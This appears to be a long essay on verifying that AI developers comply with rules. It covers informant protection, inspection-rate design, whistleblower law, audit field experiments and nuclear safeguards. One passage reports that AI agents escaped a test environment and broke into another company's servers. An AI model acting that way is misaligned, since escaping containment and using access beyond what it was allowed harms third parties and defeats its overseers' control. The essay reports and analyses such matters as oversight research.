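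If the agency inspects only after a complaint, the company can threaten insiders with severe retaliation and never have to carry it out, because an insider who believes the threat stays quiet and no inspection follows. The agency receives no complaint and may conclude that the company is complying.

Suppose a company threatens to punish an insider if inspectors arrive. When they arrive without a complaint, the company has to punish her even though she kept quiet, or she will not believe the threat next time. Punishing her also hurts the company, for example through a lawsuit or the loss of a good engineer, so the threat does the company more harm as unprompted inspections become more common.

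How strongly an inspection suggests that someone complained depends on the ratio between the inspection rates for accused companies and for others. If the agency inspects 50% of accused companies and 1% of others, an inspection is 50 times as likely after a complaint. A company that thought there was a 10% chance that a particular engineer had complained should raise its estimate to about 85% when inspectors arrive. If the agency instead inspects 10% of the others, the ratio is 5 to 1 and the estimate rises only to about 36%.

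A numerical example from Chassang and Padró i Miquel shows how the company would respond. The company gains 5 by breaking the rule and loses 10 if inspectors come while it is doing so. Each unit of harm it inflicts on the insider lowers its own payoff by 20. If the company is guilty, an inspection is worth 4 to the insider when she reported the violation and 1 when she did not.

| Accused companies inspected | Other companies inspected | Ratio | What the company does | Complaints |
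|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 | Breaks the rule and lets the insider report | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 | Complies | None |
| 50% | 1% | 50 to 1 | Breaks the rule and silences the insider | None |
| 100% | 0% | No limit | Breaks the rule and silences the insider for free | None |

If inspectors come 50% of the time when the insider reports and 1% when she is silenced, the company has to threaten her with a harm of about 4.1, which would cost it about 81 to inflict. The threat and the inspection together cost the company about 0.9 on average, so it keeps about 4.1 of its gain. If the rates are instead 50% and 10%, silencing her would cost 10.5 on average, more than twice the gain. Letting her report costs 5, which exactly cancels the gain, and by assumption a company that only breaks even stays honest.

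No complaints arrive in three of the four rows, but the company complies in only one of them. With these payoffs, silencing the insider becomes worthwhile once the ratio passes about 9.7 to 1.

Adding more insiders would not by itself solve the problem. In an extension of the model with several insiders, a company that gains from breaking the rule can still silence all of them if the agency inspects only after a complaint. The company can threaten to punish everyone, and it never has to carry out the threat if everyone stays quiet. This result depends on staff believing the threat, though, and a few hundred researchers with good job offers elsewhere might not.

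### Deniability first, then more inspections

Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude from this that an agency should first inspect enough companies at random that insiders can plausibly deny having complained. Once complaints arrive, it should raise both inspection rates while keeping the ratio between them constant.

If the agency in the table started at 10% and 2%, the company would still break the rule, since it would lose only 1 on average, but the insider would report it. If the agency then multiplied both rates by five, complaints would stop because the violations had stopped. If it moved to 50% and 1% instead, complaints would also stop, but because the insider was afraid to report. A fall in complaints is therefore reliable evidence of fewer violations only if the ratio between the two rates has stayed the same.

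The result also holds for a large group of companies that differ in ways the agency cannot see. If the share of companies facing a complaint falls from 30% to 10% while the ratio of inspection rates stays constant, the share breaking the rule has fallen by at least 20 percentage points. The number of complaints at a single pair of inspection rates is compatible with any amount of misconduct. Frontier AI has too few developers for such estimates, but a lack of complaints still doesn't show that they are following the rules.

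Giving insiders deniability requires inspecting honest sites. Among 1,000 honest sites, a 10% inspection rate means 100 inspections that find nothing, compared with 10 at a rate of 1%. With the payoffs above, the policy that works with the fewest inspections has the agency inspect half of the accused sites and about 5.2% of the others, or 52 of the 1,000. The agency would find it hard to defend in public leaving half of all complaints uninspected. If it inspected every accused site, it would have to inspect about 103 of the others to keep the ratio low enough.

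If those extra inspections are a heavy burden even on an honest company, they make honesty less attractive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example in which more random inspections lead to more corruption. Short visits are therefore better, and they also cost less.

The agency could also avoid knowing who complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that each insider privately choose between two lotteries, one that calls for an inspection 50% of the time, which signals a complaint, and one that does so 10% of the time. The agency records only the outcome. If 14% of outcomes call for an inspection, it can work out that about 10% of insiders complained, but not which ones. A bribed official would then be unable to tell the company who complained. He could still ignore the outcomes, so insiders would need a second place to report.

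### Hiding a tip among AI inspections

The agency could visit each frontier developer in a random 10% of weeks, or about five times a year, and raise the chance to 50% in the week after a tip. Inspecting 10% of developers each year would mean visiting each one only about once a decade. Visits that follow a tip would have to look like the others. If inspectors usually spend a day on general questions but go straight to one server after a tip, the company learns as much as it would from a leaked complaint.

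A tip could also guide which hashed records a verifier picks in Cankaya's proposed system, and the system's random checks would hide the informant best when the violation is large. Suppose an engineer reports that a secret training run took place in March. The verifier could add a few records from that run to its usual sample of 5,000. If 0.1% of all the work was illicit, a random sample would have caught some of it 99.3% of the time, so the discovery would be little evidence of a tip. But if the engineer reported ten dangerous requests among billions and the verifier found them, the company would know that this was almost certainly not by chance.

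### Reaching people whose own government is watching

An insider in a country that is itself breaking an agreement risks more than their job. Baker and colleagues point out that common tools for private communication, such as encrypted websites and the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or who works under a camera. They propose that the foreign verifier secure an office near the workplace for employees to visit.

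If only informants went there, the visits would expose them. The agreement could therefore require the host to send relevant employees regularly, for visits of equal length, so that informants could plausibly deny having reported anything. The host might send impostors or leave out the people who know most, so the verifier would check publications and social media and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs require. An impostor could also tell the verifier about the deception. Sending everyone is impractical for a chipmaker such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to choose the most relevant staff.

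An employee may be able to expose a violation without having known about it beforehand. The host could load its declarations onto a computer in the secured office, and the employee could compare those about his own work with what he actually did. Representatives of both sides would supervise from a position where they couldn't see the screen. A researcher who knew that his team had used 5,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed 2,000. Baker and colleagues also mention offering informants asylum, which may be the only protection that matters to someone whose government regards the report as treason.

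Verifiers can also question staff who don't want to report anything. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another about details, especially if interviewers question them separately. Better lie detectors would make these interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies, the remaining option in this group, can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the host country's cooperation. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would have trouble checking what either power told them because agencies rarely reveal their sources.

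### What the law protects now

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

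California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of serious safety incidents. Builders, electricians, and purchasing and finance staff are among the people most likely to notice a secret data centre, and they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

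The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 through which insiders can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, European law has also protected them from retaliation for doing so. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel to report to someone outside the American government, which is useful if that government is captured, but the legal protection may not prevent her employer in California from firing her.

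There is no equivalent federal law in the United States. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to ban retaliation against people who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government, and that 22 groups support the bill. In mid-2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no progress beyond the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

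### The OpenAI firings

A recent test of these protections came around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said that the company fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

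*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. The disappearing messages don't show whether they did, since people use them to hide leaks and also to protect themselves from an employer they fear.

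An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI retaliated or enforced a reasonable rule, and other employees may not be able to either. In both cases, a cautious colleague could conclude that talking to an outside evaluator is dangerous. Phone checks also defeat the protection that random inspections offer, because an employer who can read an employee's messages doesn't need to guess who talked from an inspector's visit.

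Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but the timing shows a gap in such commitments. A company can admit an evaluator and still decide which employees may speak to it and how. SB 53 does not clearly help, since METR is not among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected. An evaluator's contract could instead name staff whom the company may not discipline for answering the evaluator's questions.

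The lawmakers' letter also gives some support to the claim that insiders see problems early. It says two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the people responsible heard the warning and changed nothing, which is a good argument for a channel for reporting outside the company.

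Other cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, left Anthropic in September before agreeing to testify to the New York City Council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Employees who resign can speak without risking their jobs, but they can no longer see what the company is doing.

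### Paying informants

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the fines their tips help bring about. It awarded about $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues, so the fines behind those awards must have totaled at least $2 billion. These sums show that insiders provide valuable evidence under a system that pays them, but not how many would have come forward without the money or how much fraud the prospect of a report prevented.

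In the model of retaliation, a reward also makes an insider harder to frighten, so the company has to threaten her with something worse, which costs more to carry out. If a reward raised the value of a successful report from 4 to 10 in the earlier example, the agency could let the ratio rise from 9.7 to about 22 before silencing her became worthwhile for the company. The agency would then need to inspect only 2.3% of unaccused companies instead of 5.2%. The payment has to stay secret, or it will expose her as surely as an inspection would.

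A share of the fine would be a weak incentive under the American state laws. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, so an informant who received 10% to 30% of it could expect $100,000 to $300,000, while Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so the same share could bring an informant at a company with $10 billion in sales between $30 million and $90 million, but the AI Act offers no such reward. States that want to keep their fines low could pay informants a fixed sum from public money, or make the company replace the salary and shares they lose.

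### Grudges, spies and small teams

Rewards and deniability also help people who lie. An employee with a grudge, or one working for a competitor, could have inspectors sent to an honest company and then deny having complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel include such insiders in their general model, where even an honest company may have a reason to use threats. Their rule of raising both inspection rates together still works. As with an alarm from a hostile monitor, a complaint should lead to an inspection but not count as proof. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that someone can confirm independently.

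Espionage is a more serious worry when employees report to a foreign government. An employee who meets its officials privately could hand over a model's code as well as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance which violations employees may describe and which questions the verifier may ask. Employees could not bring out digital copies of models, data or code. They could also tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets, which would give the host some protection.

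A report is less likely when fewer people know about a violation. If only ten people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report is under 10%. A government could choose those ten for their loyalty and watch them closely. But it would have more trouble keeping the group that small if it also had to defeat other checks. A hidden data centre needs builders, equipment suppliers and maintenance staff, and tampering with chips needs rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to offer most of them a way to report.

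Automation could shrink the group further as AI takes over more of the engineering, but the group would still include executives, data-centre staff and anyone the law required to supervise the models. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring companies to train the AI systems that do this engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that training, but whoever removed it would then know about the violation and could report it.

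## Do audits work in corrupt settings? The field experiments

Most of the case for the four approaches so far rests on models or on systems that nobody has built. But economists have tested audits on factories, village roads, town halls and hospitals in places where cheating was common, so we can see whether real auditors respond to incentives as the factory inspector does in Ortner and Chassang's model.

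### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to commission a private audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as an AI developer will under the Illinois law. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not measuring anything.

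The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

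The researchers also ran backchecks at plants that had stayed in the old system, to measure how much the auditors there were lying. Those auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% did according to the backchecks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to 5–6%.

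Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The reform also didn't make honest auditing especially profitable. It raised the average fee by only about $420, while an auditor who began taking real measurements spent about $520 more per audit. A likelier explanation is that auditors no longer gained business by being lenient, because plants could no longer choose their auditors. Random assignment would remove the loss in the earlier example, where an AI audit firm lost 20 on average by being strict.

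The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the researchers tested random assignment, central payment and backchecks only as a package. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no randomised comparison supports that conclusion.

### Why plants cleaned up only in part

Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall coming from the dirtiest plants. The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

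The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A truthful report was therefore dangerous for a very dirty plant but not for one slightly over the limit.

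A second trial in Gujarat supports this reading. The researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator to raise the number of government inspections from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) covers both trials and reports a preliminary analysis in which the extra inspections led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. Inspecting AI developers more often could likewise fail to change their behavior if the findings have no consequences.

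### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build gravel roads with government grants. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The other villages faced the usual 4% chance of an audit.

Once the roads were finished, engineers dug holes in them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. Olken counted the difference between the resulting cost estimate and the village's accounts as missing spending. Some material always disappears during construction, so his team built four short test roads to measure normal losses and adjusted for them.

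Missing spending averaged about 24% across all villages. It was 27.7% without the audits and 19.2% with them, or about 8 percentage points lower. Most of the estimates are close to that figure, although one is about 5 points and could be due to chance. The audits also appear to have been worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Officials who knew an audit was coming still could not account for almost a fifth of the money. The main problem was that audits rarely gave prosecutors enough to act on. Auditors found fault with 90% of villages, but mostly for things like missing receipts or irregular tenders. Bribed auditors seem to have been a smaller problem, since villages that the auditors marked down for poor administration also tended to have more money missing by the engineers' measure. Public embarrassment and the loss of votes were more realistic threats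 than prosecution. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that audits brought missing spending down to about 6%.

He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on total theft. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, which gave individual workers a reason to complain, but not the theft of materials, which made up most of the cost and belonged to no individual.

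In some villages an anonymous comment form came with the invitation. The forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools sent them home with pupils, but made no difference when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads could influence who received a form, and they appear to have favoured people who liked the project, since the forms from their areas came back with higher marks even though more money was missing. An AI company could weaken its anonymous reporting channel in the same way by controlling which employees heard about it.

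### When monitors rely on each other

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzed Olken's data and found that monitoring by villagers reduced missing spending where no audit was planned. Missing spending was about 30% with neither kind of monitoring, 21% with invitations or forms sent through schools, 19% with an audit and 20% with both, so adding villagers' monitoring to an audit did not reduce it further. Villagers who knew that government auditors were coming attended fewer meetings and raised fewer problems, perhaps because they thought their efforts no longer mattered.

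Olken did not design the experiment for this comparison, and some of the groups are small, but the result is a warning for anyone who wants to protect AI oversight by adding monitors. In the earlier example, four monitors who each found half of all violations when honest missed 17.9% of them. If each relied on the others and found only a quarter when honest, they would miss about 46%. A regulator can discourage this by giving each monitor work that nobody else will do and testing that work separately.

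### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003 the Brazilian federal government has chosen municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Ten to fifteen auditors usually spend a week or two in each place, then send their report to prosecutors, the federal police and the local legislature, and publish it online.

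*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. The lottery made the two groups similar, and both had faced the same chance of selection. Auditors found 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities, but no significant difference in ordinary mismanagement. News of an audit also appears to have affected neighbouring mayors. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with a 7.5% fall in corruption.

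The 8% figure understates the whole programme's effect, because the comparison group also faced the risk of an audit. Avis and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which the federal agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

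A previous audit also made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction about 20% more likely. The absolute increase was small, about half a percentage point a year on a base of 2.6%. Almost all of the increase came from municipalities with a judicial district, which suggests that audits lead to legal action mainly where there is a court nearby.

Avis and colleagues considered whether voters, rather than courts, had made mayors more honest. Corruption fell about as much among second-term mayors, who cannot run again, although this estimate is imprecise. It also fell by 12.7% when the same mayor faced two audits within one term, before voters could replace him. Better candidates did not start running for office either. The researchers' model attributes 94% of the reduction to consequences other than losing an election, mainly legal penalties and damage to reputation. A later summary, J-PAL's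 *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, gives nearly 72%. The exact share depends on the model, but both estimates attribute most of the reduction to these non-electoral consequences.

In Indonesia, by contrast, prosecutions were rare and elections seem to have mattered a great deal. The two results are compatible if audits work through whatever punishment officials fear. Lagunes (2017) argues more generally that monitoring works only if wrongdoers risk punishment.

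Unlike the Indonesian study, the Brazilian study relies on the auditors' own reports to measure corruption, so a mayor who had learned to bribe auditors would appear to have become more honest. Avis and colleagues think this unlikely because the agency hires auditors by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams. Earlier research by two of the same researchers found no sign that auditors had manipulated their reports.

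### Pay and audits in Buenos Aires

Well-paid auditors may be harder to bribe, but only if they might get caught. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) examined the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997. Since the supplies were standard goods, an unusually high price could point to a kickback. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of a government crackdown, then rose again but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

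Higher wages for officials made no difference during the first months, when the threat of an audit was strongest, but were associated with lower prices later, when that threat was moderate. This fits Ortner and Chassang's model, in which the wage needed to keep an inspector honest rises as the chance of exposure falls. Officials' existing pay may already have been enough to keep them honest at the height of the crackdown. Raising auditors' pay without also checking their work would be a poor use of a regulator's money.

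### Where the corruption went

Officials who can no longer steal materials may profit in other ways. In the Indonesian villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; 30% of all households had such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken thinks the officials were probably replacing theft with favours to their families, though he could not rule out that relatives were more reliable workers.

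Evidence from Brazil points the other way. In *Audits and Government Hiring Practices*, Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found that audited municipalities later had about 12% fewer employees hired at the mayor's discretion rather than through the usual examination. They employed about 60 fewer people in total and provided similar public services. Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors had switched to other kinds of fraud or moved spending into different sectors.

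One possible reason for the difference is that Indonesian officials knew which project the auditors would examine, while Brazilian mayors could not tell what a future audit would cover. AI auditors should therefore keep part of their programme secret. If they examined only released models, a company could take shortcuts with the models it used internally.

### Whether the effects last

Each of these experiments gave officials and auditors only a short time to adapt. Olken warned that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they met repeatedly, and suggested rotating auditors often. Duflo and colleagues measured the effect over two years and thought it could weaken if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors. Avis and colleagues mention that municipal audits in Puerto Rico reduced corruption at first, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds. Politicians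 there could predict when audits would happen. In Brazil, where audits were unpredictable, the change in hiring lasted at least four to five years.

Gujarat's regulator has since adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and implemented the changes in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also describes the new rules. 3ie's list of approved changes omits the accuracy bonus, although the trial gave some sign that it had helped. Adoption shows that a regulator was willing to run such a system, but not that auditors have stayed honest under it. During the trial, the researchers chose the auditors and raised the money, and they had no reason to favour a particular plant. A government department taking over these jobs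 may come under pressure from local industry.

### From factories to AI developers

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against letting AI developers choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest. They acknowledge that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully in a market with few firms, but note that having few firms did not keep reporting reliable in the United States. The remedies they tested will be harder to apply to AI than their diagnosis of the problem.

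One difficulty is that there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, whereas Gujarat had 473 plants and about 40 audit firms. If there were five developers and a regulator rechecked one audit in five, an auditor who lied about the same developer every year would have a 33% chance of going five years without a recheck. With so few developers, the regulator should recheck every audit. It would also struggle to measure whether its system worked, since Avis and colleagues needed about a thousand audits to detect a change of 8%.

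Random selection can still be useful inside each company. Brazil's federal agency randomly selects the projects its auditors inspect in each municipality, and the auditors may not add others on their own. An AI regulator could list 200 factual claims from a developer's safety documents and randomly select 20 for a second team to check. If ten of the 200 were false, the team would have about a 66% chance of checking at least one of them. An auditor friendly to the developer could not steer the second team towards claims he knew were true.

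A larger obstacle is that AI developers could gain far more from a false audit. The Gujarat plants each had less than about $2 million invested, and the gap between the best and worst auditor fees was only about $350. Suppose an AI developer could save $100 million by skipping a safeguard, and the state had a one-in-five chance of discovering a false audit. By the formula for the factory inspector, the auditor would have to stand to lose $500 million for bribery not to work. If discovery were certain, $100 million would be enough, but that is still far more than any individual auditor earns. Better pay can help against small favours, but protection against bribes this large has to come mostly from the difficulty of corrupting several people at once and from penalties for the developer.

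Those penalties also matter once the audit is honest. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could close them. A $1 million fine would not have a similar effect on a developer that saved $100 million, however accurate the report was.

All the main results also depended on a figure that someone else could check. A second technician could measure the same chimney, an engineer could dig up the road, and an economist could compare the price of the same hospital supplies. Some facts about AI can be checked in nearly the same way. Inspectors can count chips, and a verifier can rerun a hashed workload, which is probably the closest equivalent to digging up the road. A second team can also repeat a safety test on a stored copy of the same model. But two honest teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A regulator that paid them for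 matching results might also encourage both to run the same easy test.

Many important questions about AI safety can't be answered with a single number, such as whether executives took a warning seriously or whether a safeguard would withstand an untried attack. An auditor who mainly checks whether a developer followed its own procedures risks repeating the experience of the auditors in Indonesia, who found faults almost everywhere but seldom found enough evidence to justify punishment. Audits should therefore combine a review of the paperwork with some direct tests that can show that a safeguard failed.

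Expertise may be the hardest part to supply. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the scheme than it needed, and the engineering colleges that rechecked their work had no clients to protect because they never audited plants of the same class. In AI, the people able to recheck an audit often work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so replacing them every year could make their audits shallow. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings like this, but longer assignments give the company more time to befriend its auditor. A reasonable compromise would be to assign an auditor for three years and send a different team to recheck the work each year, with neither allowed to take other work from the developer.

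### The honest tier above the monitors

Corruption was common in all four places, but in each study someone above or outside the people under suspicion was willing to check them and had the power to ensure that a report had consequences.

| Place | Who might cheat | Who had to stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Plants and the auditors they hired | The researchers, who assigned and paid auditors; the colleges that rechecked readings; the regulator, which punished plants |
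| Indonesia | Village officials | The central government's audit agency, and villagers or superiors willing to act on its reports |
| Brazil | Mayors and municipal staff | Federal auditors, police and prosecutors, and the courts |
| Buenos Aires | Hospital purchasing staff | The government officials who ran the crackdown |

The people under suspicion were also much weaker than those checking them. A village head on Java could not dismiss the national audit agency, and the mayor of a small Brazilian town had little influence over the federal police. A leading AI developer is in a different position because the government that audits it may also depend on its models, count on its investment and want it to beat foreign competitors. None of these studies tested a situation closer to that one, such as whether Brazil's federal auditors could expose the federal government that employs them.

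A captured government could also abuse the reforms. If officials assign the auditors, they can give a favoured company a friendly one and call the choice random. Brazil partly guards against this by publicly drawing the municipalities it will audit, alongside the national lottery, and inviting political parties, the press and civic groups to watch. A state could draw its AI auditors the same way, from a list published beforehand. The public would then know the choice was fair, but the government could still ignore the auditor's report.

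## Does inspection work when the host government resists? The arms-control record

Brazil's federal auditors could rely on police and courts that the mayors did not control, but arms inspectors have no such authority above the governments they inspect. Their rules account for the possibility that the host is lying. Their record is the closest thing we have to a test of whether outsiders can catch a state cheating when it controls the sites, the staff and the paperwork.

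In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the systems that look for secret bomb programmes, count American and Russian missiles, and monitor for nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, although few governments are known to have tried to cheat under one. Earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites. Undetected cheats would not appear in this record, but Baker doubts there are many, because governments that build a bomb usually want others to know, and their successors often reveal old programmes.

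### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. Each state signs a safeguards agreement, lists its nuclear facilities and reports how much uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors concentrate on these materials because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb.

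A state's false report is easier to disprove when it is detailed. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the agency later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a state's reports of its nuclear material with what they find. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. The agency aims to detect the removal of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, though critics think a bomb needs much less. For the most sensitive materials, it aims for at least a 90% chance of detection.

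Suppose a store has 200 containers of plutonium and the host wants to steal 8 kilograms. If the host takes 4 kilograms from each of two containers, precise measurements of 21 containers chosen at random would catch the theft only 20% of the time, but a quick weighing of all 200 would reveal it. If the host takes 400 grams from each of 20 containers, the quick weighing might miss the theft, but the 21 precise measurements would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those containers. Inspectors therefore use both methods.

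Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container between visits, and cameras show whether anyone has approached it, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can find particles of nuclear material that the host failed to clean up.

These methods work best at sites the state has declared. Since the late 1990s, many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report related activities such as making the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice to take environmental samples. A host that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

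The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council because it cannot verify that the state is complying, without having to prove that the state is building a bomb. A host therefore gains less by hiding the decisive evidence. In practice, the agency tolerates considerable delay. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

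### Iraq's undeclared buildings

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and raised no alarm. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to build a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. The agency learned how far the work had advanced only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and inspectors received much wider powers.

The negotiators who wrote the original safeguards agreements largely expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought governments would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Iran, Libya and Syria later built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing. A clean inspection of a declared site is therefore weak evidence that a country has no secret facilities elsewhere.

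The agency had also been more cautious than its agreements required. After 1991 it decided that it already had the authority to take environmental samples and to demand building designs earlier, and began to do both. An inspectorate can fail this way without anyone bribing or pressuring it, if it gets used to asking only for what its hosts will readily grant.

Iran is the main test of the Additional Protocol against a government that resists. Inspectors requested access to three suspected sites, at least some of them after tips from other states, and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The Protocol's wider powers let them show that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but they could not establish what had happened at the sites because Iran cooperated only partly.

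### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The next month, the country declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990. The IAEA checked this by comparing the plutonium with the waste left over from separation, which should have matching chemical and isotopic signatures if they come from the same batch of spent fuel. They did not match, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

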